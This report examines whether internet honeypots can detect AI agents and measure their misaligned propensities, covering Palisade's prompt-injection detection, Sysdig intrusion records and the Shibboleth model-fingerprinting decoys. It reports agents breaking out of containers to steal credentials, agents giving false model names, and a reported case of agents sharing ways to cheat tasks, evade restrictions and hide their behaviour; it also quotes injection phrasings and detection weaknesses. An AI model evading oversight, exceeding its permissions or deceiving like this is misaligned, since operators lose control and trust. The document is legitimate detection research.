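# Measuring the misaligned propensities of third-party AI agents with honeypots

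## Honeypots, AI agents and the idea of a propensity

A honeypot is a decoy computer system set up to attract intruders and record what they do. It may look like a poorly secured server, a database or a folder of confidential files, but no real work depends on it and it has no legitimate users. Security teams have used honeypots since the 1980s to catch human intruders and the automated programs that scan the internet for weak machines. More recently, researchers have also set them up for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on computers. Besides counting attacks, some of these researchers want to learn how often agents run by other people do things that nobody authorised. Whether a honeypot can measure this depends on what researchers can learn from its records about a visitor whose model, instructions and purpose they do not know.

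### How honeypots work

On an ordinary server, traces of an intruder are mixed in with thousands of lines of routine activity. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, describes separating the two as slow work that requires expert knowledge of the particular network. A honeypot has no routine activity, so Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treat any interaction with one as suspicious and expect almost no false alarms. But an employee who wasn't told about the decoy may open it by accident, and a search engine's crawler will request any public page it finds. Contact therefore shows that a visitor went somewhere it had no business being, but not why it went there.

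The best-known early case began in August 1986, when someone broke into the computers of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how the laboratory left the intruder's way in open and attached printers to the incoming lines to record every keystroke. Over the next ten months, staff watched the intruder attack about 450 computers, enter more than 30 of them, and search the files for words such as "nuclear" and "norad". The calls came from Germany, but they were too short for telephone technicians to trace them further than a particular city. Stoll's team therefore wrote several files of invented text about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the time. They made the files readable only by their owner and the system manager, and added an alarm. The intruder found the files and spent more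 than an hour reading them, which gave the technicians time to complete the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to a secretary who existed only in the files, asking for documents that the files had mentioned.

The design of this bait made the visit informative. Nobody could open the files without first taking over a manager's powers, so an accidental reader was unlikely. The subject matter also made the team's first guess, a student prank, harder to believe. But Stoll could not identify the reader from the files alone and needed the telephone companies for that. The suspicion of espionage rested largely on the letter.

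Honeypots later became routine. In 1991 Bill Cheswick of AT&T Bell Laboratories confined an intruder to a sealed-off part of a machine and watched them for several months. Niels Provos wrote Honeyd, a program that simulates a network of decoy machines and imitates the small technical details that scanning tools use to recognise real machines. Amazon now runs MadPot, a system with tens of thousands of sensors that mimic customers' cloud machines.

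Decoys differ in how much they let a visitor do. A low-interaction honeypot imitates only the surface of a service, such as a login prompt, and answers a few commands with prepared replies. It is cheap and carries little risk, but Bridges and colleagues cite expert opinion that it will probably never convince a skilled human attacker. A high-interaction honeypot runs a real or nearly real operating system, on which the visitor can explore, install programs, fail and try something else. It costs more to run, and a visitor may use it to attack other machines if the owner is careless. Medium-interaction programs lie in between. One of them, Cowrie, imitates a computer that accepts remote logins, and Palisade Research adapted it for its honeypot for AI agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues estimate that prices range from a few thousand dollars for a simple ready-made decoy to tens of millions for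 a large company's deployment. The level of interaction matters a good deal to anyone studying behaviour, because a full machine records a sequence of choices, while a login prompt records little more than an attempt to enter.

### AI agents and the people who run them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. The model writes a command, other software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write the next command. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent gives up. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, supplies the tools, the memory and the standing instructions. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and gives it its task. The operator is often distinct from the developer, the company that trained the model. For example, if a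 bank uses a commercial model to check invoices, the bank is the operator and the company that trained the model is the developer.

The harness also affects how safely an agent behaves. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reviews several experiments on this effect, including one in which Yin and colleagues tested agents on 750 tasks in physical or simulated surroundings and found that the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of underlying model. The same model may therefore behave well in one harness and badly in another, so a finding about "the model" is, strictly, a finding about the model, its harness and its instructions together.

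A third-party agent is one run by someone other than the researcher. Through a honeypot, the researcher sees the agent's commands, their timing and the network address they come from. The researcher can't see the agent's model, harness or instructions unless the agent discloses them or the researcher finds a way to elicit them.

Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it, to change what the agent does. It works because language models cannot reliably tell their own instructions from other text they read. A criminal might hide a sentence in a web page that directs any agent reading it to send its user's files to a stranger. A honeypot's operator can use the same technique to detect agents, by planting an instruction that a language model might follow but a person or a simple program would almost certainly ignore.

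### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something an agent is able to do, and a propensity is how likely the agent is to do it in given circumstances. An agent may be able to copy a password file, for example, and its propensity to do so includes how often it copies one when its task does not call for it. Evaluators have long concentrated on capabilities and have only recently begun to treat propensities formally.

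Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model in educational testing. In that model the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance changes near that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so the model needs a second curve that falls:

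P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range in which it helps with the task, and A scales the peak to 1. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The even chance of $30 is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless system takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the $10, though both may be able to do the arithmetic. In tests on six families of models, propensities estimated from one set of questions predicted behaviour on others, and using capabilities and propensities together improved the predictions.

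The four tendencies in those tests were mild, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, and the results are not direct evidence about theft or sabotage. To estimate θ, the evaluator asks the same system many questions with known limits. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which extends the method, also proposes shifting the system's tendencies by rewriting its standing instructions and then scoring the answers. A honeypot keeper cannot rewrite a third-party agent's instructions and may see the agent only once.

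Misaligned acts also differ from misuse, which is harm that an agent does because its operator told it to. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using its Claude Code agent against about thirty organisations. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that agents carried out 80 to 90% of the operation. A misaligned act goes against what the agent's operator or developer intended or allowed. An act can fit both definitions, since a developer may forbid an attack that an operator orders. It is best classed as misuse, because the harm starts with the order.

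An apparent example of a misaligned act came to light a year later. Reuters reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki for programmers and turned it into a message board, where they exchanged ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide their behaviour. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the edits, told Reuters: "It seems extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to do this." Her claim is an inference, though a reasonable one. The researchers tied the agents to OpenAI through the names in their messages, server logs that pointed to cloud machines OpenAI sometimes uses, and later visits to the site by company employees. OpenAI said that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not been able to review. Although the wiki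 was not a decoy, the researchers were in roughly the same position as someone running a honeypot. They had a detailed record of what the agents did, but had to work out from the outside whose agents they were and what those agents were supposed to be doing.

### Two proposals for rogue-agent honeypots

The idea of using honeypots to look for misaligned agents in particular, rather than attackers in general, appeared in 2025 in *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots*, a post by a writer using the name Ozyrus on LessWrong, an internet forum where people often discuss AI risk. Ozyrus argued that a runaway agent, meaning one that acquires money and computing power outside anyone's control, might already exist, and that testing models before release would not reveal it. Ozyrus proposed setting out offers that would be very valuable to such an agent but nearly useless to people or businesses.

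The post includes a list of possible baits, which Ozyrus obtained by asking Claude for ideas for a story. Among them are:

- cloud computing services that ask for almost no identification
- data centres that sell bandwidth and storage with no questions asked
- weakly guarded databases of AI research
- server farms that look abandoned but still have power and a network connection
- cryptocurrency mining pools that skip the usual identity checks

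Ozyrus wanted the first decoys in place early, while there were few agents, to establish a baseline. Further decoys would range from crude to well hidden, and all of them together would act as a "threat barometer". Activity at the crude decoys alone would suggest that runaway agents were at an early stage, while activity at the well-hidden ones would be a reason for alarm. Ozyrus acknowledged that a very capable system might recognise every trap or not need what the traps offered, and that a warning might come too late to act on. Ozyrus still thought the effort worthwhile because less capable runaway agents would also be dangerous and would be easier to catch.

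The requirement that bait be useless to people is the most valuable part of this proposal, but most of the bait on the list doesn't meet it. Computing power without identity checks, for example, is useful to fraudsters and illicit cryptocurrency miners. Few goods are useful to a runaway program but worthless to a thief, so a rise in the barometer could simply reflect an increase in human crime.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues included a similar idea in a longer plan, published in May 2026, for detecting cyberattacks by AI agents. Most of the plan concerns agents that attack on somebody's orders, and they call the search for runaway agents more speculative. They reason that an agent that sustained itself without human control would have to obtain computing capacity, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency or access to further systems. Decoys near clusters of AI chips, stores of cloud credentials and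 cryptocurrency wallets might therefore provide one of the few early warnings available. These targets also attract ordinary criminals, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge in a note that telling highly autonomous agents under human control from those outside it is an important unsolved problem.

The paper makes a stronger case for decoys inside an organisation that runs its own agents. Such an organisation knows what each agent is permitted to access, so an agent that opens a decoy placed beyond those limits has exceeded its permissions, whatever the reason. An AI company could plant files that look like a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and watch for any agent that tries to move them. Even then, the paper lists three possible explanations: an outside attacker may have redirected the agent, a malicious employee may have reconfigured it, or the agent may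 have drifted from its task on its own. On the open internet, whoever runs the honeypot doesn't even know what each agent is permitted to do.

### Five kinds of visitor

Suppose that a decoy server holds a file of cloud passwords, and that the log shows a visitor opening the file and trying one of the passwords. At least five kinds of visitor could have left that record:

- a person typing commands
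- a fixed script that tries the same steps on every machine it reaches
- a person who asks an AI system what to type and then types it
- an AI agent whose operator told it to break into servers
- an AI agent whose operator gave it some harmless task, such as repairing a program, and which took the passwords without permission

Bridges and colleagues divide attackers into scripts, AI agents and humans. This suits their purpose, since a decoy has to fool an agent in much the same way whoever sent it. But it is too coarse for studying misalignment, because it groups agents that were told to attack with agents that exceeded their instructions by attacking. Only the second kind bears directly on misalignment. An agent that attacks on command is evidence of misuse, and perhaps of a model that refuses too little, but it has done what its operator wanted.

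Prompt injection complicates the last kind. An agent on a harmless task may read an instruction planted on another website and come to the server because of it. Its operator did not want the visit, so the act is misaligned by the definition, but it is weak evidence that the agent would take passwords without such prompting. The honeypot's log does not show what the agent had been reading or what task it had received, so the keeper cannot tell from the log alone whether a visit was injected, unprompted or ordered by the operator.

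## What honeypots on the open internet have caught

Since 2024 several groups have put decoys on the public internet and searched the logs for AI agents. Most wanted to know whether any visitors were hacking agents and, if so, how many and how they worked. None measured misalignment, which would have required knowing what each agent's operator had told it to do.

### The Palisade honeypot

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran the best-documented deployment. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) adapted Cowrie, the decoy for remote logins, to look like a vulnerable server. They ran it on ten network addresses in several countries and gave some of the machines domain names that suggested government defence work. They also had the machines listed on Shodan and Censys, search engines that attackers use to find exposed computers.

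Most visitors to such a server are simple scripts, so Reworr and Volkov added two tests to pick out language models. The first is a prompt injection, written in plain English in the server's replies. A person could also read and follow the instructions, so the second test measures how quickly the visitor responds. In early trials the project treated a reply within about 1.5 seconds as too fast for a person, and the second version of the paper raises the threshold to 1.7 seconds. Speed alone can't identify a language model, since about 96% of all interactions took less than 1.5 seconds. Palisade calls a visitor that passes the injection test a potential agent, and one that passes both tests a confirmed agent.

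Before deploying their honeypot, Reworr and Volkov tested different prompt injections on their own agents. "Ignore previous instructions" worked less well than an "important message" written to look like a note from the agent's user. The note was less effective when it included a request for the agent's standing instructions. So they decided to ask visiting agents to run a harmless command first, and to ask for the instructions only after an agent had complied.

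In a successful session, the visitor logs in and receives a welcome text containing a note from "Sam" that asks the language model to enter the command cat8193 before continuing with its task. Cat8193 is an invented command, so a script or a human attacker would have no other reason to type it. If the visitor runs uname, a routine command that prints the name and version of the system, the reply includes another notice about a secret command, which is cat8193 followed by a key. The key is the name of the first US president. A visitor that types "cat8193 /Washington" has understood the hint and passes. The server then announces a second level and prompts the visitor for a poem about its "initial purpose and goals on this server", which is an indirect way of asking for the operator's instructions.

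### Fourteen detections in 21 million attempts

Palisade Research has published running totals in its paper and on a public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*. Mittelsteadt and colleagues give the latest figures, from early 2026.

| Date | Attempts | Potential agents | Confirmed agents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 813,202 | 6 | — | Reworr and Volkov, first version |
| After about three months | 8,130,731 | 8 | — | Reworr and Volkov, second version |
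| February 2025 | 10,832,565 | 8 | 1 | Palisade Research |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 | Palisade Research |
| Early 2026 | over 21 million | 14 | 3 | Mittelsteadt and colleagues |

There were fewer visitors than attempts, since one address made 156,368 of the attempts. The fourteen potential agents also came from only seven addresses, with six from two neighbouring addresses and four from a third. None of those ten passed the timing test, and the three confirmed agents each came from an address with a single detection. There may have been far fewer than fourteen agents, and some of the potential ones may have been people.

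The honeypot logged more than four million further attempts after December 2025, with no new detections. Agents may still have visited undetected, since newer models may ignore the planted notes. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) found prompt injection generally unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5.

The visitors that Palisade caught revealed little about themselves. In one session the visitor followed the note from Sam and took an average of 1.6 seconds to reply, but the attempt to extract the visitor's instructions failed. The visitor in an earlier session also complied, but it often waited more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought a person was probably typing. As in the rest of the traffic, these visitors changed passwords and login keys or collected basic information about the machine. A decoy like Cowrie gives an intruder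 little else to do, so even a capable agent might have left an unremarkable record.

The honeypot was also likely to miss whole classes of AI-assisted attack. Reworr and Volkov point out that it cannot detect people who use AI only for narrower tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that most of its traffic was probably opportunistic scanning of low-value targets, but they still took the low numbers as a sign that autonomous hacking agents were not yet a significant force. That was a fair reading of one honeypot's figures, but by the time they published it in May 2026, other researchers had begun to record much more elaborate intrusions.

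### An anonymous visitor to a decoy website

Mario Candela built a decoy website with Beelzebub, an open-source honeypot framework, and hid instructions for AI agents in its pages. Within hours of going online, the decoy received 58 requests in 19 minutes, according to a summary of his 2026 write-up on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. The requests all came from one exit node of Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses by passing their traffic through a chain of relays.

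Candela attributed the requests to an AI agent because of how the visitor behaved. The visitor switched between curl (a command-line download tool), Python and what appeared to be a web browser. It found fake credentials in comments in the pages' source code, which a browser does not display. Its requests came in bursts with a "sawtooth" rhythm, and it changed its approach partway through.

This is weaker evidence than Palisade had for its confirmed agents, because the reported evidence doesn't include the visitor obeying a hidden instruction. Human security testers also switch tools and read page source. Many people can use the same Tor exit at once, so the 58 requests may have come from more than one person, although it would be a coincidence for several strangers to find a new decoy in the same 19 minutes. An agent is a plausible explanation, but the case adds at most one visitor to the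 count.

### The intrusions that Sysdig recorded

The most detailed records from 2026 come from Sysdig, a cloud security company. Its researchers watched attackers exploit a flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a browser. The flaw let anyone who could reach an unpatched copy run commands on the machine hosting it. Sysdig does not call the affected machines honeypots in its posts, though The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers had earlier used the same flaw against honeypot systems.

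*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion on 10 May, the first Sysdig had captured in which an agent did the work after the initial break-in. The attacker entered through marimo and began searching for cloud credentials within thirty seconds. About an hour later, someone used the stolen credentials to fetch a login key for another server. The intruder then copied the contents of an internal database over eight sessions on that server, which took 113 seconds in total. The timeline adds up to 69 minutes, although the attack's length is given as under an hour in the post's summary.

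Clark argues that a language model composed the commands during the attack. One block of commands opened with a comment in Chinese that meant "See what else we can do". The visitor put separators between results and limited the length of long outputs, which makes them easier for a program to feed back to a model. It also took passwords and key names from the output of earlier commands. Clark emphasizes that the visitor went straight to a table called "credential" in a database it knew nothing about, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the visitor had requested a list of the tables eight seconds earlier.

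The same attack shows how counting agents by address can overcount them. At one point the attacker sent twelve requests to the cloud provider in 22 seconds from eleven different addresses.

Sysdig had better evidence of an agent in a second intrusion, on 29 May. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) reports that an error message on the machine contained a canary, a planted marker that pointed to another address on the server. The visitor read the message and requested that address. Its software also echoed an instruction that a person would not have seen on screen. The canary suggests that someone had prepared the machine to expose agents, whether or not Sysdig would call it a honeypot.

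This time the log records a long series of choices. The marimo program was running inside a container, a compartment meant to isolate it from the rest of the computer. The visitor first checked several possible ways out. It found that it could send commands to Docker, the software that manages the containers, and used it to create new containers with full access to the host machine. It read the host's password file and login keys through these new containers. It then used a token from the original container to copy the secrets of the whole cluster of machines, including database passwords and an OpenAI access key. Before sending its main scripts, it tested the delivery method with the word "hello". Clark reports that each further step depended on the result of the previous one.

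Sysdig calls such an attacker an "agentic threat actor", which Morin (2026) defines in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026* as an operator whose capacity to attack comes from an AI agent instead of a human at the keyboard. Morin's main example is JADEPUFFER, an extortion campaign in which an agent broke into a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The agent searched for valuable credentials, moved on to a database server and encrypted more than 1,300 configuration entries. When a login failed, it worked out why and sent a corrected version within 31 seconds. Morin writes that "a human pointed AI at a target", which would make JADEPUFFER a case of misuse.

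The marimo intrusions probably were as well, since a criminal operator would want stolen credentials and databases. But the published records do not include the operators' orders, so we cannot rule out that an agent went further than its operator intended, for example by copying a database when told only to look for passwords.

### Decoys that imitate AI services

Another group of 2026 deployments recorded much larger numbers, but they mostly counted attacks on AI systems rather than by them. The attackers may be ordinary scripts or people.

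*OllamaDrama* (2026) presents a decoy of this kind and reviews an earlier one, HIVE-AI, which imitated five services that programs use to send requests to language models. HIVE-AI collected 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days. *OllamaDrama* notes that HIVE-AI ran briefly at a single site and served mainly to check that the defensive system worked. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a network of decoy AI systems that recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts. Neither total separates agents from other visitors.

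### Agents on ordinary errands

An agent with a harmless task would be the most useful visitor for studying misalignment. Two observations from 2026 come closer to that case.

*Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) used an ordinary personal website. For eleven days in April, its pages carried one of three hidden prompts, chosen at random, in white text one pixel high. Each prompt told any agent reading the page to contact a specific address and give its own name. One imitated the tool-call formats of several AI systems, another was in everyday English, and the third was written to look like a reminder from the agent's own system. The site logged 59 requests to the address, of which 11 came from setting up and testing the experiment. The other 48 can't be counted as 48 confirmed agents, because full confirmation required a visitor to supply both the prompt's code and its own name.

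The website, unlike a honeypot, had legitimate readers, such as agents looking up the site owner's publications for a user. If such an agent obeyed the hidden text, it showed only that it was vulnerable to prompt injection.

OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* relays a report of 31 August 2026 from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors online attacks. Someone had found a decoy that imitated a language model service and included it in an offer of "free" models. A real coding agent then connected to the decoy and sent its session history, file contents, working directories and a list of its available tools.

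The decoy thus received the kind of context the other honeypots lacked. With a session's history, a researcher might be able to compare an agent's actions with its assigned task. This case involved no misaligned act to assess, since the agent was presumably using the service its operator had chosen, and the decoy sent no requests for the agent to run its tools.

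## Telling AI agents from people and scripts

A honeypot's log doesn't record whether a visitor is an agent, a person or a script. Researchers have to infer this from signals, which are behaviours they expect to be common among agents and rare among other visitors. A signal's sensitivity is the share of agents it correctly identifies, and its false-positive rate is the share of other visitors it wrongly identifies as agents. Researchers have used or proposed six main signals, each based on a different assumption.

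| Signal | Assumption | Agents it misses | Visitors it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying planted text | Only a language model follows an odd instruction in a server's reply | Models that resist injection; agents whose harness cuts the text | People who do what the text says |
| Fast replies | Models answer sooner than people can type | Slow models; agents that wait for approval | Most scripts; people who paste prepared commands |
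| Acting on comments or error messages | Scripts don't understand prose | Agents that never fetch the text, or ignore it | People who read page source; scripts that search for passwords |
| Changing tools or plans | Scripts follow a fixed sequence | Agents that succeed at once or leave early | Skilled people; scripts with built-in fallbacks |
| Declared identity or credential | Operators identify their agents honestly | Agents without a credential | Anyone using a copied name or stolen credential |
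| Self-description | A model knows its name and gives it | Agents that give no name | Anyone who types a model's name |

### Signals in behaviour

Timing, apparently the simplest signal, depends heavily on the agent. Reworr and Volkov chose the time limit for Palisade's honeypot by measuring agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A model that reasons for longer before each command would exceed the limit. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, instead proposed that an agent pauses while its model reads and plans, then carries out several actions in a burst, so that some gaps last less than a second and others much longer. Both descriptions may fit the same agent, since a harness can run one command per model reply or several. A keeper who knows neither the model nor the harness has no good way to set the limit.

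Requiring a visitor to pass both of Palisade's tests removes many false positives, but it also excludes some real agents. If 50% of agents pass the injection test and 60% pass the time limit, and the two results are independent, only 30% pass both.

Acting on a page comment or an error message is good evidence that a visitor isn't a script only if the action requires understanding the text. The visitor to Candela's decoy website found fake credentials in page comments, but a script can search a page's source for anything that looks like a password. In Sysdig's second intrusion, the visitor requested an address that appeared in an error message, but programs that collect links do that too. Palisade's question about the first US president is a better test because the answer doesn't appear in the text. But people can answer it too, so even a good comprehension test doesn't distinguish them from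 agents.

People also change tools when something fails, and a script may contain several fallbacks. A change of plan is stronger evidence of an AI agent when it is fast. The JADEPUFFER agent's rapid correction of a failed login, for example, would be quick for a person and unusual for a script. But an agent that succeeds at its first attempt does not need to adapt, and a decoy that answers only a few commands gives an agent little to adapt to. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that reliable classification will need several signals together. They add that most of the candidate signals have not been validated in experiments against advanced agents that try to evade detection.

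Websites can record more than login servers can, because code in a page can log mouse movement, scrolling and typing. Choudhary and colleagues used such records to test four detectors that recognise only humans and bots. Three of the four classed between 30% and 39% of real agent sessions as human. After the team added a third category for agents, the retrained detectors identified every agent, even when the agents replayed recorded human cursor movements. This worked because the agents controlled the browser through Playwright, a program that does not produce the raw stream of pointer movements that a physical mouse does. The detectors had learned to recognise browser automation, so an ordinary script that uses Playwright would probably look much the same to them. The team could not check this because it simulated its scripts by drawing their behaviour from statistical distributions.

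### Why injection tests lose agents

An injection test detects only agents that obey text they ought to ignore. As developers train models to resist such text, the number of detections falls even if the number of agents does not. Suppose 100 agents visit a honeypot each month and 60 of them obey the planted note. If only 3 in 100 obey it two years later, detections will have fallen by 95% with the same traffic, and by half even with ten times as many agents.

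The loss also differs between models. If N_m agents running model m visit the honeypot, and a share s_m of them obey the note, the expected number of detections is

D = Σ N_m · s_m,

where the sum runs over all models. The models that obey most readily dominate the count, and the most resistant ones almost vanish from it. This is an awkward bias for anyone studying misalignment. An agent that ignores a stranger's note is, in that respect, doing what its operator wants, so an injection test tends to pick out agents that are easy to divert and to leave out those that stay on their task.

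Pasquini and colleagues tested how well prompt injection works on recent models. They planted a note on a decoy server, written in the "important message" style that Palisade uses. The note told the agent to report its model and harness to an address on the server. Five models (Claude Opus 5, two versions of GLM and two of DeepSeek) attacked the server, in 30 runs in total. No agent gave its own model name in any run, and all the agents recognised the note as a prompt injection during the attack.

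The agents did contact the address 27 times, though, with empty messages or false names. A simple script that ignores prose would have been unlikely to do this. So although the injection failed to identify any model, a honeypot keeper could still have used the contacts as evidence that a language model was present. It is unclear how sensitive this test would be, because several of the 27 contacts may have come from the same run.

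### Declared identity and credentials

Some agents identify themselves. Every browser sends websites a short description of itself, known as the user agent, but any program can send a false one. A cryptographic credential is harder to forge. Under an emerging standard called Web Bot Auth, a program signs part of each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent already sends signed requests.

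Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a fuller credential for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and banks. It would contain a permanent identifier and describe the agent's model, its permissions and the organisation responsible for it. A registry would let others check these details. In their hypothetical example, a hospital's agent carries a credential that permits it only to submit insurance claims. When the agent starts requesting a patient's past insurance records, the insurer's security team sees the mismatch and blocks it.

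Such a credential would be unusually useful in a honeypot because it would show what the operator had permitted, though not why an agent exceeded those permissions. In the invented example, the hospital finds that the agent had read a malicious prompt, and the credential remained valid throughout.

The larger problem is that these schemes are voluntary and some agents do not identify themselves, as Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) point out in *FP-Agent*. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that agents running on an attacker's own models will mostly lack credentials, and that agents working through an ordinary browser session will have no straightforward way to present one. They also note that Web Bot Auth identifies an organisation without distinguishing its individual agents. A missing credential would be suspicious if most agents carried one, but people, scripts and most agents currently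 lack them, so a missing one is weak evidence of what a visitor is.

### How Shibboleth identifies models and harnesses

A decoy can also get an agent to describe itself. *Say Shibboleth*, by Pasquini and colleagues, describes a system that does this without planting instructions for the model. The system imitates services that hold something an attacker wants, such as passwords or deployment keys, and requires the attacker to complete steps that reveal information about itself before releasing them.

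One decoy imitates a server that provides tools to AI agents. It opens a session only if the visitor names the model it is running, and presents this as a normal connection requirement. It rejects badly formatted names and names on a list of common false answers. Shibboleth takes the first valid name as the answer.

To obtain the keys, the agent must also write short documents, such as an entry for an operator's log or a risk assessment. Models differ in their wording and organisation, and Shibboleth uses these differences as a second source of evidence. It counts the sequences of two to five characters in each text and gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the collection. Averaging these weighted counts over a visit gives a fingerprint, f. Each known model m has a template, T_m, which is its average fingerprint in earlier test attacks. Shibboleth chooses the model that maximises

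cos(f − μ, T_m − μ),

where μ is the average of all the stored fingerprints, and the cosine measures how similar two patterns are. Shibboleth uses this result only when the visit contains no valid declared name.

Different harnesses leave different traces. Some hide passwords before the model can read them, some stop slow commands sooner, and some run several tool calls at once. Another decoy tests for all three features, and each result rules out some harnesses.

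The tests covered 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.6 and several versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM. Most ran in three harnesses (Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode). A fourth, Claude Code, was used only with Claude Opus 5. The agents received seven kinds of attack task, from finding weaknesses to copying data. Guessing the model at random would be right about 7% of the time.

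| Decoy | Declared name only | Writing only | Combined | Combined, unseen harness | Combined, unseen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server | 88% | 45% | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Change-approval desk | 90% | 54% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Remote login | 84% | — | — | — | — |

In a separate test, Shibboleth identified the correct harness in 92% of runs. In about half of the runs, it relied on weaker evidence, which could have come from the model's own choices rather than the harness.

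The steady results on unseen harnesses and tasks come mostly from the declared names, which need no training data. Accuracy from writing alone fell from 45% to 36% on unseen tasks at the tool server. Pasquini and colleagues did not measure accuracy on unseen models, and they refined the decoys using attacks by five of the same 15 models. The writing test always returns the nearest known model, so it would misidentify an unfamiliar one. A declared name can identify such a model. In a small public deployment, Shibboleth identified one attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which was in the tests, but nobody outside that attack can confirm that the name was true.

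Agents often give false names. In the main tests, 7,854 of the 16,925 names they sent belonged to another model. Many of these were names of retired models, which are probably common in training data. Eight of the 15 models called themselves just "claude" at least once when they were something else. So when a visitor claims to be Claude, as agents on Tencent Cloud did, the claim is weak evidence by itself.

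Pasquini and colleagues also instructed six models to give a particular false name, and the agents did so in 92% of runs. The accuracy of identifying models by their declarations fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of identifying them by their writing fell only from 81% to 77%. The team proposes accepting a declared name only if Shibboleth has a template for that model, which raises combined accuracy to 79%. But this rule would also discard true declarations from models without a template, which could include visitors like the one that named DeepSeek-V4.1.

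Shibboleth assumes that the attacker is an AI agent. If a person wrote the log entry, the writing test would still return the name of a model. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption when identifying the models behind browsing agents, and leaves a separate detector to determine whether the visitor is an AI agent. The paper also tests how its classifier handles unfamiliar agents, by training it on all but one of the agents and checking whether it labels the missing one as unknown. A similar test would show how Shibboleth handles new models.

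### Visitors that fit more than one category

Some visits combine a person, a script and one or more models. For example, a person may approve each command before an agent runs it, so that the commands look like a model's but the timing looks like a person's. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that pauses at decision points may indicate this kind of review, although a slow model or a poor connection could also cause them. The slow visitor that Palisade took for a person might have been an agent under review. Approval also affects whether an act is evidence of misalignment. If the person knowingly approved the theft of a password, the act was misuse, even if the model suggested it. It is less clear how to classify the theft if the person approved every request without reading it.

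Other attacks use a conventional program that calls a model for part of the work. In June 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team documented LAMEHUG, malicious software that requested commands from a language model during an attack. If such a program requests commands once and never returns the results, the model can't adapt to them, and the program is not an agent in the usual sense. A prompt injection in the server's reply would never reach the model. A test of writing style might still flag the visit, because a model wrote the commands.

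A single attack may also involve several models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an attack on the Mexican government that used both Claude Code and GPT-4.1. Shibboleth averages all the text from a visit into one fingerprint, so the fingerprint of a visit by two models might resemble neither. Several declared names don't prove that several models were present, since agents gave at least two different names in 31% of Shibboleth's test runs, each of which used one model. Some harnesses also have a second model summarise long results for the first. For such visits, recording which parts of the work a model appears to have done would be more accurate than putting the whole visit into one category.

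### Testing detectors with known visitors

The most direct way to measure a detector's errors is to send known agents, people and scripts through the same honeypot and see how the detector classifies them. All three groups should have the same goal, so that the detector can't tell them apart by their tasks. The people should include experienced security testers, and the scripts should include tools that attackers use. Researchers should keep some models and harnesses out of the detector's development and use them only in the final test. Visits that involve human approval or several models need their own category.

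Measuring a detector's false-positive rate requires especially large samples. If a detector flags none of n independent script visits, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After a thousand visits without a false alarm, the rate could therefore still be about 0.3%. Honeypot logs from before AI agents existed could supply many more visits by people and scripts for testing passive signals such as timing, but not for testing injection, because those visitors never saw the planted text.

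Fayolle and colleagues came closest to a complete validation. They sent six known agents and six conventional tools to nine decoy websites and visited the sites themselves as the human group, producing 1,383 usable visits. A classifier identified the correct tool or human group 60% of the time using only network addresses, and 45% of the time using only the opening message of the encrypted connection. Accuracy rose to 93% with browser details, such as screen size and software version, and to 99% with all the information combined. Agents on the researchers' own computers were the hardest to identify from network data because they shared addresses and encryption settings with the human visitors.

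The 99% figure applies to tools that were already in the classifier's training data. The researchers split the visits at random, so the same agents appeared in training and testing. The human visits came from only two Linux computers, and the researchers left the simplest scripts out of the classification. The visitors' task was also to fill in a form, which is very different from breaking into a server.

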